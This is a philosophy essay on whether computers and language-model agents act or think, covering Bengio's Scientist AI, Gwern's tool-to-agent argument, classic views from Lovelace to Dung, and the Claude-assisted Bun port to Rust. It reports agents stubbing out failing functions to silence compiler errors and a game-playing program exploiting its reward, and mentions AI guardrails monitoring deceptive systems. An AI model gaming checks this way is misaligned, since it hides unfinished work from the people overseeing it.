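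Such a machine may not be a thinker. Strawson would say it isn't one unless it has experiences, however good its predictions are. Stalnaker's definitions also seem to rule it out, but for a nearly opposite reason, which is that it has no desires for its beliefs to help satisfy. Someone who thinks believing is a matter of responding to evidence could disagree with both.

### Why tools might become agents

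Scientist AI resembles an older idea called tool AI. Holden Karnofsky proposed in 2011 that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one, but doesn't drive the car. Gwern objects in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools like this will be less intelligent and less useful than agents.

According to the argument about intelligence, a good predictor already has to choose which parts of its input to concentrate on, how long to compute and which data to learn from. Gwern calls these choices actions, and argues that systems trained to make them well will learn more from less data. There is also no sharp line between an algorithm's inner choices and its choices about the world. A drug trial that adapts to its results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need, and choosing which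 patient gets which drug affects those patients.

Part of this argument depends on a broad use of the word "action". A neural network selects something when it gives more weight to one part of a picture, but so does a person's visual system when it picks out an edge, and that isn't an action by the person. Selection inside a computation need not involve a preference about the world. The drug trial is a better example for Gwern, because to run it, something has to choose what happens next outside the computer.

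Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor doesn't have to gather information itself. The scaffold, or a person, can search databases and order experiments, then give the Predictor the results. If the system learns which searches to run, it should judge each search only by whether it makes the predictions more accurate. They accept that training the Predictor itself on the effects of its own actions would bring back the pressure they want to avoid. This is a good answer to the claim that computing is already acting in any dangerous sense, but it doesn't show that a Predictor trained under these restrictions would be as capable as an agent trained without them.

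Gwern's economic argument is simpler. People want directions so that they can arrive somewhere, and they would rather not drive. Keeping a person in charge also takes time. If human checks account for half the time needed to make a trade, speeding up the rest can at most double the speed, and a competitor who removes the checks will win. *Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, adds that a tool could itself recommend becoming an agent. It argues that a capable tool, if asked for the best plan with the available resources, may identify itself as one of those resources and propose a plan in which it acts.

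Bengio and colleagues concede that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent, even by accident. A program would only need to ask it repeatedly what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and carry out each answer. They propose having another Scientist AI check the questions and answers for danger, and say that laws and international treaties will also be needed. The 2026 paper also allows for a Predictor inside an agent, but leaves the safety of such agents for later work. These replies are about how to make an agent safer, and do little to answer Gwern's prediction that people will keep building agents.

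LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025, is developing the design. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, he planned to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the leading systems. He said that a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced the mathematical argument in July 2026. The paper lists the requirements for turning ordinary text into labelled claims but gives no finished method, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* describes the honest AI as still being built. Nobody can yet compare a full-scale Scientist AI with an agent to see how much the lack of goals would reduce its intelligence.

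## Whether computers do anything themselves

Gwern and Bengio disagree about which machines people should build, but both assume that a machine can at least predict or plan something. Some philosophers deny even that. They hold that a computer is an instrument, and that its users or makers do whatever it seems to do, just as a person, rather than a pencil, writes a letter. If they are right, no computer is an agent, and if thinking is something a thinker does, no computer thinks.

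### Lovelace's remark and Turing's replies

In 1843, Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She warned readers against exaggerating its powers, and wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" but could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. She therefore denied that the engine could originate anything, but allowed that it could *do* things. This is a narrower claim than the one people often cite her remark to support, that computers are mere instruments.

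Alan Turing replied to her in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He said that machines frequently surprised him, although some people take her remark to mean that they never can. Often the surprise came from his own hurried, mistaken calculations of what they would do. He thought his opponents assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. The rules of addition determine the total of a long column of figures, but someone who knows the rules still has to add up the column to find the total.

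Turing expected a critic to say that when a machine surprised him, the surprise came from a creative act of his own and was no credit to the machine. He answered that being surprised by a person or a book takes the same creative act. This is a fair answer, but surprise is still weak evidence that a machine has ideas of its own, because the weather, which has no ideas, often surprises forecasters too.

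Turing's better reply to Lovelace was about machines that learn. He proposed building a machine like a child's mind and educating it, partly by reward and punishment. He pointed out that its teacher would often know very little about what was happening inside it. Such a machine might do things that nobody knew how to order it to do. Engineers now make language models in a broadly similar way, by training them on examples rather than writing down the rules the models end up following. A defender of Lovelace can still say that people chose the examples and the training method, so whatever the machine does ultimately comes from them.

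### "Only programmed"

This defence uses the same standard as the old claim that matter only passes motion on. The computer runs because of the programmer, just as the billiard ball rolls because of the cue. But the programmer isn't a first source either, since her parents and teachers influenced her and natural selection shaped her brain. Turing asked whether anyone could be certain that his own original work was not the growth of a seed that teaching had planted in him. If such outside influences mean that a machine does nothing itself, then people do nothing themselves either.

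A programmer has a purpose for her machine, while natural selection has no purpose for anyone, but this difference probably doesn't matter. Suppose a couple want a mathematician in the family, so they select an embryo for its genes and hire tutors as soon as the girl can talk. If she grows up and proves a theorem, she is the one who proves it, not her parents. Now suppose that lightning strikes a scrapyard and happens to fuse some of the metal into a working calculator. It would be strange if this calculator added numbers by itself while an identical one from a factory did not. So whether a thing was designed for a purpose doesn't seem to affect whether it acts.

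Dietrich (1990), in *Computationalism*, treats people and machines alike. He examines what would follow if cognition consisted in computing functions. Once a programmer or evolution has fixed a procedure, he says, the initial state determines the order of the steps, apart from random events. He concludes that neither computers nor people would make decisions, if deciding means wilfully selecting among alternatives. Someone who is sure that people do make decisions, even though evolution fixed their procedures, can instead conclude that having a fixed procedure doesn't prevent a machine from deciding.

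A critic of machines would do better to point to something that they lack now, wherever they came from.

### Whether a calculator adds

Fred Dretske argued in *Machines and the mental* (1985) that even the most sophisticated computers lack something essential to rational agents, which he thought was meaning. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), he distinguished what agents do with instruments from what the instruments do themselves. For example, a carpenter puts up a shelf with a hammer, but the hammer only strikes the nails. When someone enters 67 + 78 on a calculator, voltages change and segments of the display light up. People have assigned numbers to these voltages and shapes, but Dretske concluded that the calculator itself handles only electrical impulses and doesn't even do arithmetic.

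His argument is roughly this:

1. To add, a thing must use symbols that mean numbers to *it*.
2. A calculator's symbols mean numbers to the people who use it, but nothing to the calculator.
3. So the calculator does not add. Its user adds by means of it.

Dretske held in 1985 that for symbols to mean something to a machine, some of them would have to be actual signs of the conditions they stand for. A person's word "dog" is connected to dogs because the sight or sound of one can prompt her to use it, but a sentence about dogs that someone has typed into a computer has no such connection. In a 1988 passage quoted in Egan's *How to think about mental content*, Dretske added that a system must be able to get things wrong before it can mean anything by getting them right. A faulty calculator that shows 135 is wrong only by our standards, like the comparator with an offset.

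Larry Hauser argued that his pocket calculator thinks in a 1991 talk, which appears in Hauser and Rapaport's *Why Isn’t My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (2005). He calls the calculator Cal and reasons that calculating is thinking and Cal calculates, so Cal thinks. Most people reject the conclusion, but Hauser finds both premises more obvious than the claim that Cal doesn't think. He rejects any test for thinking that would exclude Cal if it would also exclude people, or if we could never tell whether other people passed it. One objection is that computers can only do what we tell them. Hauser replies that the critic would have to show that some human acts are free in a way that no computer's could be, and he has no idea how anyone could show this without relying on how free we feel.

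Hauser objects to Dretske that a person blind from birth can know that fire engines are red and that red is a colour. Helen Keller could neither see nor hear, yet the words in her books surely meant something to her. Numbers are an even harder case for Dretske, because nobody has seen or heard the number two. Dretske might say that someone who means two by "2" must at least be able to count pairs of things. Hauser answers that Cal can count key presses and how many times it has repeated a step.

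This last move seems too quick, because a turnstile also counts, and few people would say that the number on its dial means anything to it. In his 1986 paper, Dretske sets a stricter requirement, that symbols must have some relevance for the thing that manipulates them. Nothing goes better or worse for Cal if it miscounts. So Hauser may have met the demand for a connection with the world, but he has not shown that the numbers matter to Cal.

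William Rapaport, who commented on the talk, thought that pocket calculators think in a weak, unexciting sense, but not in a stronger one. Hauser claims little more than this. He says only that Cal has at least one kind of mental state with content, and leaves open whether it is conscious or has a self.

Dietrich suggests a way to say what a calculator does without asking what its symbols mean to it. He imagines two devices that give the same products. To multiply 4 by 7, one adds up four sevens, while the other looks up the answer in a stored table. He says that only the one that adds is a multiplier, because the other carries out no multiplication procedure, and someone must already have worked out the products to fill its table. The user's purpose doesn't settle the matter, since a calculator doesn't become a doorstop when someone props a door open with it. Dretske could accept that the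 devices work differently and still call multiplying an operation rather than an action, but he would then have to say what turns an operation into an action.

### Searle on borrowed meaning

John Searle thought that the symbols in a computer have only derived intentionality, like a street map, which is about a city because people read it that way. A traveller's belief that the station is to the north is also about the city, but not because anyone reads it that way.

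In John Searle's best-known example, from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering strings of Chinese characters with other strings. People outside find his answers sensible, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a program specifies only how to handle symbols according to their shapes.

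In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) argued that computing depends on an observer. A heart pumps blood whatever anyone thinks about it, he said, but a voltage counts as a 1 or a 0 only because someone, such as an engineer, treats it that way. He added that by the standard definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because the movements of some of its molecules matched the program's structure.

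Searle admitted that a better definition might exclude the wall, perhaps by requiring a program's states to cause one another. WordStar shows a different letter when the user presses a different key, but the wall has no keys. He thought an observer would still have to assign the symbols. An example that supports his view is a circuit whose output is high only when both of its inputs are high. It computes "and" if high means 1, but "or" if high means 0.

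But changing the labels doesn't change when the output goes high. If the circuit controls a lock, the door will open for the same inputs whatever we call them. So Searle may be right that we decide which function a machine computes, but it doesn't follow that we do everything the machine seems to do. A messenger who carries a letter in a language she can't read doesn't tell the recipient the news, because the sender does that, but she does deliver the letter. Searle would point out that she understands where she is going and why. That is a good reply, but it requires the premise that nothing can act unless it understands something. Bacteria and spiders seem to act without understanding anything, so this premise is hard to accept unless being alive can take the place of understanding.

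### Concern and self-maintenance

Alva Noë thinks computers have no stake in anything. He begins *Rage against the machine* (2024) by claiming that computers don't do anything, and don't even compute. Any intelligence we associate with a map or a calculator, he says, belongs to the people who invented or use it. Animals are different because the world is always disturbing them, and this is why anything matters to them at all. Someone learning the piano has to adapt her hands and posture to the instrument. She finds this hard and resists, and Noë thinks that music comes out of the struggle. Speakers likewise change their language by continually questioning one another's words. Computers, in his view, only make moves in games that people invented for their own reasons.

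Noë blames Turing for making machines seem more like us than they are. Turing's test uses typed messages so that, he said, the players' voices would not give them away. Noë objects that typing also removes the breath, movement and feeling of speech, and leaves only the part that a machine can handle.

His argument needs three steps:

1. A thing does something only if it has concerns of its own and can resist.
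2. Computers have no concerns and never resist.
3. So computers do nothing.

Most of the essay supports the second step. Noë describes human activity very well, but he doesn't show that all doing involves struggle just because human doing does. It is also unclear how much resistance he thinks acting requires. If it requires criticising or arguing about how a thing is done, then spiders do nothing, even when they spin webs. Noë quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought that having a world begins with mere irritability, which spiders have. But a program that changes course when a test fails also responds to a disturbance, at least outwardly. Noë would say that the failure doesn't bother the program. He is probably right about most programs, but he still needs a reason to think that only things that can be bothered can act.

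In a 2011 passage quoted in the blog post *AI as applied philosophy* (2011), Noë described intelligence without mentioning concern, as "appropriate and autonomous responsiveness to the world around us". A machine could come much closer to meeting that description than one that required concern. Noë's later claim that computers "make no new games" is also doubtful. Cameron Browne's program Ludi produced the rules of Yavalath, a board game that a publisher went on to sell. A player wins by getting four pieces in a row, but loses by getting three in a row first. Noë could reply that Browne wanted a new game and Ludi didn't. That may be true, but it wouldn't show that computers never make new games.

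In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger offers a more precise standard, which spiders and even bacteria can meet. A living cell makes its own proteins and membranes and uses them to keep itself going. Jaeger thinks this gives every organism its own goal of staying alive. A bacterium that swims towards food is pursuing that goal, although it has no thoughts or intentions. An algorithm gets its goals from a programmer or user, even when it can choose among tasks without supervision. Jaeger concludes that an algorithm acts on behalf of an agent or does not act at all.

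That conclusion isn't enough to show that algorithms do nothing, since a solicitor who acts on behalf of her client is still acting. Jaeger could answer that the solicitor has goals of her own, such as earning her fee. His argument therefore depends on two premises: that only a thing that maintains itself can have its own goals, and that only a thing with its own goals can act.

People who starve themselves for a cause seem to be counterexamples, because they act against their own survival. Jaeger says in a footnote that most self-sacrifice in nature benefits relatives or other members of the species, and that suicide has to overcome a strong instinct to live. He could add that a hunger striker's cells continue to maintain themselves while she refuses food.

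This answer fails in a stranger case. Suppose a woman's body stopped making or repairing any of its own parts, and doctors kept her alive by having technicians replace each part as it wore out. She would still write letters and argue with her visitors, and it would be absurd to say that the technicians wrote the letters. So a person could act without maintaining herself. Jaeger might say that she got her goals earlier, when she was an ordinary organism. All goals so far may well have begun in ordinary organisms, but the scrapyard calculator gives us reason to doubt that a thing's history determines whether it can do something now.

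Jaeger also assumes that living and computing are fundamentally different. *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* (Gardels, 2026) reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika of Google consider life computational, while the neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness is inseparable from biological life. If Agüera y Arcas and Manyika are right, being an algorithm can't by itself prevent something from acting, because bacteria would be running algorithms too.

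### Who ported Bun to Rust?

A recent software project shows what these views imply about a machine that does more than add. Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig, and it kept having memory errors. Another language, Rust, prevents many of these errors, but Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and he thought translating them by hand would take three engineers about a year. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he translated them in 11 days in May with Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is the company's own account of its product.

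Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. After a trial on three files, he ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Typically, one copy wrote code, two others looked for faults, and another fixed them. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first draft took about two days. None of it worked, and Sumner counted about 16,000 compiler errors (The Pragmatic Engineer gives 1,600).

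Sumner watched the results, and when something went wrong he usually changed the instructions instead of fixing the code himself. When the agents began replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty stubs, which removed the error messages without translating anything, he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. The problem stopped within hours. When all the tests passed, he checked that they were really running and merged the code. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. His team later found and fixed 19 faults that the port had introduced.

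Sumner writes "I rewrote Bun in Rust", and also that Claude wrote 1,300 lines a minute at its fastest. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, a post on his blog, Willison (2026) calls the project an extremely sophisticated piece of engineering, which is praise for Sumner. But crediting Sumner doesn't mean the agents did nothing. Christopher Wren built St Paul's Cathedral, and so did the masons. To show that only Sumner ported Bun, a critic has to show that the agents were more like Wren's compasses than like his masons.

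Lovelace's view fits this project surprisingly well, because Sumner wanted a mechanical translation with as few changes as possible, which left the agents little to originate. But he did not know how to order every step. In one draft, the program released a piece of memory while another library was still using it. A reviewing agent that had only the changed code found the fault, and a short correction fixed it. Sumner had ordered a search for faults but had not told the agents about this one.

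On Dretske's view, whether the agents did anything themselves depends on which of his conditions we apply. The error messages they processed came from faulty code and changed when the code changed, which is a much richer connection with the world than Cal's count of its key presses. But if the symbols must also matter to whatever handles them, the agents do not meet the condition any more than Cal does, since there is no sign that it mattered to them whether Bun crashed.

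Searle can say that the Rust code means something only because programmers agreed on what it means, even if nobody has read every line. But the port also had effects that don't depend on how anyone interprets the code. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, runs on Bun, and its typical start-up time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds after the tool switched to the new version.

Hauser's argument that Cal calculates is harder to apply to the agents. He says that Cal calculates because a person who worked through Cal's procedure by hand would be calculating. With enough patience, a person could also work through Claude's procedure by hand, but she would be multiplying and adding enormous quantities of numbers. Like the man in Searle's room, she might have no idea what she was producing, which in this case would be Rust code. Even if Hauser is right that a calculator calculates,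 he would need another reason to say that Claude was porting Bun.

Noë's account is most convincing on why the port happened. Sumner says he was tired of going to sleep worrying about crashes, and no agent had that worry or asked whether Rust was a good idea. Yet Noë also says that people criticise what they are doing as part of doing it, and half the agents in a typical group had no job except to criticise. They criticised because Sumner told them to, but a human reviewer may also criticise code only because it is her job.

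Jaeger is right that Sumner set the project's goal. He can also explain the stubs by pointing to a badly worded instruction, much as a saw cuts where you push it, not where you meant to cut. Another fault is harder for him to explain. The ported code used the number 64 as a temporary stand-in for a larger value, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached that limit. Sumner is answerable for the fault because he merged the code, but he doesn't seem to have chosen the number. The code even had a comment marking it as temporary. If the agents were only instruments, either Sumner wrote that comment without knowing it or nobody wrote it. It is more natural to say that one of the agents wrote it, whether or not it cared about Bun.

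## Which artificial systems count as agents

If one of Sumner's agents wrote the comment, it did something, and on the broadest view of agency that makes it an agent. An engineer would call it an agent anyway. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook defines artificial intelligence as the study of agents that perceive an environment and act on it. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, points out that the book assumes that artificial systems act, although AI researchers tend to be much more careful about saying that these systems understand anything.

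An electric door fits the engineers' definition of an agent because it has a sensor and a motor. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, use the door to show what philosophers think is missing. The door responds to its environment but has no say in how it responds. Many philosophers think an agent is something that things can be *up to*. For example, it can be up to a cat whether to push a glass off the table, but not whether to shed hair.

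Both uses of the word are acceptable, but people often shift from one to the other. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium in May, Facal (2026) describes how this shift leads people to credit AI systems with choices and even intentions in public discussion.

### Floridi and Sanders on mindless agents

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, offered a definition that is stricter than the engineers' but doesn't require a mind. It has three conditions:

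- **Interactivity:** the thing responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** it can also change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether something meets these conditions depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features that an observer chooses to look at. For example, in 1961 Donald Michie built a machine that played noughts and crosses. It consisted of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position, containing coloured beads that stood for moves. Michie chose each of the machine's moves by drawing a bead at random from the box for the current position. He added beads for moves that led to a win and removed beads for moves that led to a loss. The machine is adaptable at the level of abstraction of an observer who sees only the moves, because its way of playing changes with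 experience. It is not adaptable at the level of an observer who watches Michie with the boxes, because he follows a single fixed rule for adding and removing beads.

Autonomy, as Floridi and Sanders define it, is a weak version of being active in the sense of beginning a change. A wound clock has it, since its hands move without any new stimulus, and only its lack of adaptability keeps it from being an agent. Their definition doesn't include the whole-agent sense of "active". *From AI to Octopi and Back* argues that an octopus's tentacles meet all three conditions but aren't agents. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and an arm can do a good deal without direction from the brain. But when an arm catches a crab, we say the octopus caught it.

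Floridi (2023) argues in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* that language models such as ChatGPT can act successfully without understanding anything. If he is right, being an agent does not show that a system thinks, even if every thinker must be an agent.

In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Van Lier objects that ChatGPT doesn't produce meaningful text by itself, because a user has to write a suitable prompt, check the answer and correct it. Van Lier therefore thinks the user and the model write the text together, as a "collaborative agent", a term from the philosopher Sven Nyholm. This agent has some intelligence, since the user understands the text.

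That describes someone drafting a letter with ChatGPT quite well. It is less true of agents that check one another's code overnight, although Sumner still wrote their instructions and judged the result. A deeper problem with the objection is that one partner's intelligence doesn't make the other intelligent. A sheepdog rounds up the sheep without knowing why they have to leave the field, even though the shepherd knows. If the model does its share of the work without understanding it, most of Floridi's claim holds. Van Lier could answer that the model is only a part of an agent, like the octopus's arm.

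Floridi and Sanders start by describing an agent as anything that produces a change in its environment. They admit that this description doesn't distinguish a man called Jan from an earthquake, but their three conditions rule the earthquake out because it can't change the rules that govern its behaviour. Van Lier also complains that the initial description would make "agent" mean little more than "cause", and she is right, but her complaint doesn't apply to their full account.

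### Dung's five dimensions

Leonard Dung thinks that a plain yes or no tells us too little about a system. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes agency along five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness.** The system seeks out or maintains certain states in many kinds of situation, even when something disturbs it.
- **Autonomy.** It starts behaving without anyone having to set it going. It has more autonomy if it learns, and if it can develop goals that its designer didn't deliberately give it.
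- **Efficacy.** It affects the world directly, so nobody has to carry out its decisions for it.
- **Planning.** It does things because they will be useful later, and it has learned that they are useful.
- **Acting for reasons.** It has beliefs, and it can consider its reasons *as* reasons and endorse or reject them. (Dung calls this dimension "intentionality", but he means much more than aboutness.)

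Dung, following Dennett, holds that a system has a goal if describing it as having one helps us predict, understand or control what it does. A bacterium that avoids poison has a goal by this test, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because there is no state that it keeps seeking.

He also recognises a higher form of goal-directedness, in which a system works out what each action would lead to and how good that would be. Psychologists test for this in animals. They might teach a rat to press a lever for sugar, then make the sugar unpleasant by pairing it with illness away from the lever. If the rat presses less when it returns, the value of the sugar was guiding it, but if it presses as much as before, it was acting out of habit.

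Dung argues that a system must be at least minimally goal-directed to score on any of the other dimensions of agency. A robot that moved entirely at random might start by itself and knock over furniture, but it would not be an agent.

Autonomy in his sense is a modest form of beginning a change, and his last dimension is close to the sense of "active" in which reasons govern what someone does. The two are almost at opposite ends of his account. Every animal has some autonomy, but humans are the only ones he is sure act for reasons.

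### Four systems compared

These are the scores that Dung's definitions seem to give to four systems:

| System | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Acting for reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Minimal | Minimal | High, but narrow | None | None |
| Chess engine | High, within chess | None or minimal | Low | Only if learned | None |
| Chatbot answering one question | Minimal | None | None | Little | Disputed |
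| Language-model agent working for hours | High | Some, once started | Low or high | Considerable | Disputed |

**The thermostat** brings a room back to 20 degrees after someone opens a window, so it maintains a state despite a disturbance. It does this without anyone prompting it or turning on the boiler. But it doesn't learn, and it doesn't act now for the sake of something later. It might not count as goal-directed either, since Dung requires a goal-directed system to pursue its goal in many kinds of situation, and a thermostat responds only to temperature.

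A chess engine works out where each move could lead and how good the resulting positions are, which Dung counts as the higher form of goal-directedness. It usually waits for someone to start a game, and its moves change only a virtual board. Planning is harder to score because Dung counts sensitivity to what will be useful later only if the system learned it. He thinks planning adds to agency only when it is flexible. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, judged positions mainly by rules that people had written, while AlphaZero learned to judge them by playing against itself. So Dung would credit AlphaZero with planning but might not credit Deep Blue, even if both gave up a knight to win a queen four moves later. This is an odd way to decide whether the machine planned the sacrifice, though it makes more sense as a way to decide whose plan it was.

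A chatbot does nothing until someone types a question, and then it only produces words. Dung suggests that the best way to predict a language model's behavior is to credit it with the goal of predicting text accurately. A single answer leaves little room for a long plan. The chatbot can give reasons for its answer and withdraw them when the user objects, but whether they are its own reasons depends on how one tests for beliefs and intentions.

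A language-model agent needs an instruction to begin, but then it chooses its own steps, such as editing files and running programs, and keeps going after a failed test. Dung would call its efficacy low if it works in a virtual environment under supervision, and high if it controls laboratory equipment without supervision. Critics can doubt that it meets Gibbons's condition of seeing something *as* a reason.

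Dung says that one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By that rule, the language-model agent has more agency than the chatbot. But a supervised language-model agent doesn't have more agency than a thermostat, because the thermostat acts on the physical world without supervision. This can't be right as an overall comparison. The rule gives this result because Dung defines efficacy by how little help a system needs, not by how much it can do.

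The scores also separate agency from thinking. The thermostat has a little agency, but hardly anyone believes that it thinks. Hauser believes that his calculator thinks, though on Dung's account it isn't an agent at all. If Hauser is right, a system can think without having any agency.

### Learning and unity of purpose

Floridi and Sanders would not count the thermostat as an agent, because it never changes its state without a stimulus and never changes its rules. The chatbot seems to fail the same standard because it waits for a prompt, which seems to conflict with Floridi's later description of ChatGPT as an agent. He could respond by choosing another level of abstraction. If we look at the output one word at a time, the chatbot keeps producing words after the prompt without further outside stimulus.

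*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a working paper updated in July 2026, also describes agency as a matter of degree. It lists seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. Expectation means assigning a value to each action the system could take, and learning means revising those expectations when an outcome is surprising. On this account, a motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any agency because it only triggers a fixed response, and an ordinary thermostat has only a little more.

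Chai and Railton consider a robot vacuum cleaner closer to being an agent if it maps a room, checks the floor for dust and decides when to run. They compare it to a sponge larva, which has no proper nervous system but swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. A grain of sand may drift along the same path, but only the larva uses what it detects to reach a destination. They don't count image classifiers as agents, because these only predict and categorise. The chatbot answering one question is close to this group, and so is the Predictor that Bengio and colleagues want to build.

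On this account, being active means using what one finds out to regulate what one does next. This differs from beginning a change, because the surprise that prompts the learning comes from outside. It is closer to the whole-agent sense of being active, because the capacities have to work together in one system.

In *Representation and Agency*, Shea (2026) thinks most accounts overlook a condition on that kind of unity. A man at a buffet wants to eat a lot and also wants his friends to think well of him. If he weighs these goals differently from one minute to the next, his actions will keep undermining each other. So an agent needs ways to keep its representations consistent and its goals in a fairly stable balance.

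On Dennett's approach, any system with goals is automatically somewhat consistent, because we can't attribute goals to a system unless its behaviour forms a pattern. Shea points out that philosophers who look for real goals inside a system have to add consistency as a separate condition, since a machine might contain many goals that don't fit together. Suppose a room has one thermostat that turns on the heating below 21 degrees and another that turns on the cooling above 19. At 20 degrees, both run and counteract each other. The pair isn't a single agent that wants a comfortable room, even though each device is consistent on its own.

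Shea says that the need for consistency grows as a system's ways of choosing its behaviour become more complex. A thermostat has only one goal, so it can't have conflicting goals. The agents that worked on Bun had many tasks, and when they replaced functions with empty stubs, they removed error messages but made the translation worse. The reviewing agents corrected this, but only after Sumner told them what to reject. It is unclear, then, whether the group had its own purpose or Sumner kept supplying one. A few inconsistencies would not settle this, since Shea accepts that people are often inconsistent too.

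### Acting without supervision and setting one's own ends

The word "autonomous" can mean that a system works without supervision or that it sets its own ends. Van Lier describes self-driving laboratories, in which an AI system proposes hypotheses, designs experiments and has a robotic platform carry them out. Such a laboratory can run for a long time without human help, but people decided what it would investigate and largely how. A learner driver, by contrast, decided for herself to learn to drive, but her instructor watches her every move and can brake for her.

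Chai and Railton think that today's AI agents mostly pursue goals that people give them, such as a passenger's destination, and choose the intermediate goals and the route themselves. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) conclude that current systems lack genuine agency, partly because their objectives are pre-programmed, but they don't rule out that future systems could have it.

Longin (2020) disagrees in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*. He starts from a theory by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, on which even a living cell is an agent because it regulates its interactions with its surroundings by norms it generates itself. Longin says all AI systems trivially meet this condition because their designers program them to fulfil some goal, such as reducing error. But the condition requires a system to generate its own norms, and a goal chosen by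 its designers doesn't satisfy that.

A system can pursue a goal that nobody intended without having set that goal for itself. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets repeatedly, and didn't finish the race. Nobody had intended this, but the program hadn't decided that circling was better than racing. Someone who sets her own ends can ask whether an end is worth pursuing and give it up if it isn't.

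A system that gets its goals from a user may still be acting, as a solicitor does for her client, but it lacks one important kind of agency, the ability to set its own goals. People don't set their own goals very often either. Jeff Sebo, one of the speakers in Facal's report, warned against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, who are also shaped by their biology and upbringing.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil look for a standard between working unsupervised and choosing one's ends by reflection, which they call authenticity. A cat that habitually pushes glasses off tables does so because of what it has itself done and learned, whereas a Mars rover does what its designers prescribe. This is a version of the whole-agent sense of "active", because what happens depends on the individual and its history. In 2024, they judged that the best language models were not yet agents, but thought that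 a model with a memory of its own past and the tools to run experiments might become one. A language-model agent that keeps notes from one job to the next, and works differently because of them, has some of this authenticity.

### Looking inside and watching from outside

These disagreements are partly about what counts as evidence. Wong separates the question of whether a system can act at all from whether a particular piece of its behaviour is an action. Philosophers have mostly asked the second question, because they took it for granted that adult humans can act. They ask, for example, how raising your hand to greet someone differs from having it rise because a magnetic pulse stimulated your brain. This contrast relies on the whole-agent sense of "active". Wong notes that we could draw a similar line in a machine, between an output it learned to produce and one that a faulty circuit caused.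 But that wouldn't show that the learned output was an action in any substantial sense.

He proposes finding out whether machines can act by studying both their architecture, as a physiologist would, and their behaviour, as a field biologist would with an unknown species. Behaviour alone can mislead, as it did with the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century "automaton" that played chess very well because a man was hidden inside. Architecture can also mislead if we take the human brain as the model for every agent. Some crows make tools even though birds lack the six-layered cortex of mammals.

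Wong proposes a method and does not assess the four systems. But the method explains why the chess engine was hard to score. A field biologist who watched Deep Blue and AlphaZero make the same move might see no difference between them, and only someone who knows how they were built or trained could use Dung's condition on planning to distinguish them.

### Whether degrees of agency replace the question

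All four systems in the table seem to be mechanisms. If even one of them is a minimal agent on Dung's account, then on that account a mechanism can also be an agent.

But Dung assumes from the start that artificial agents are conceptually possible, reasoning that an account that ruled them out could not describe how artificial systems differ in ways that matter to agency. This is a good reason for anyone who wants to compare systems, but it doesn't give Reid or Steward a reason to abandon the view that mechanisms can't act. They could say that Dung's scores only measure how closely a thing resembles an agent, just as a judge could score waxworks on how much they look like people without showing that any of them is a person.

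Dung also leaves open whether his account describes what agency really is or only offers a useful concept. If it only offers a useful concept, then whether a thermostat is an agent is partly a decision about how to use the word. Floridi and Sanders go further. On their view, one observer could correctly count Michie's matchboxes as an agent while another correctly counts them as a mere mechanism.

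Sebo recommends that we stop asking whether AI systems are "really" agents and ask instead about the capacities that matter for a particular purpose, such as deciding who is responsible for an accident. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil want to keep a threshold for agency because we treat agents and machines differently. We rely on a machine and install safeguards in case it fails, but we can trust another person to understand why something is wrong.

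Trust also comes in degrees, though. Parents let a child walk to the shop alone years before they let her travel abroad. Something that varies by degree can still have a threshold, as water warms gradually but boils at a certain temperature. Dung's own account has a threshold, since it doesn't count anything without minimal goal-directedness as an agent.

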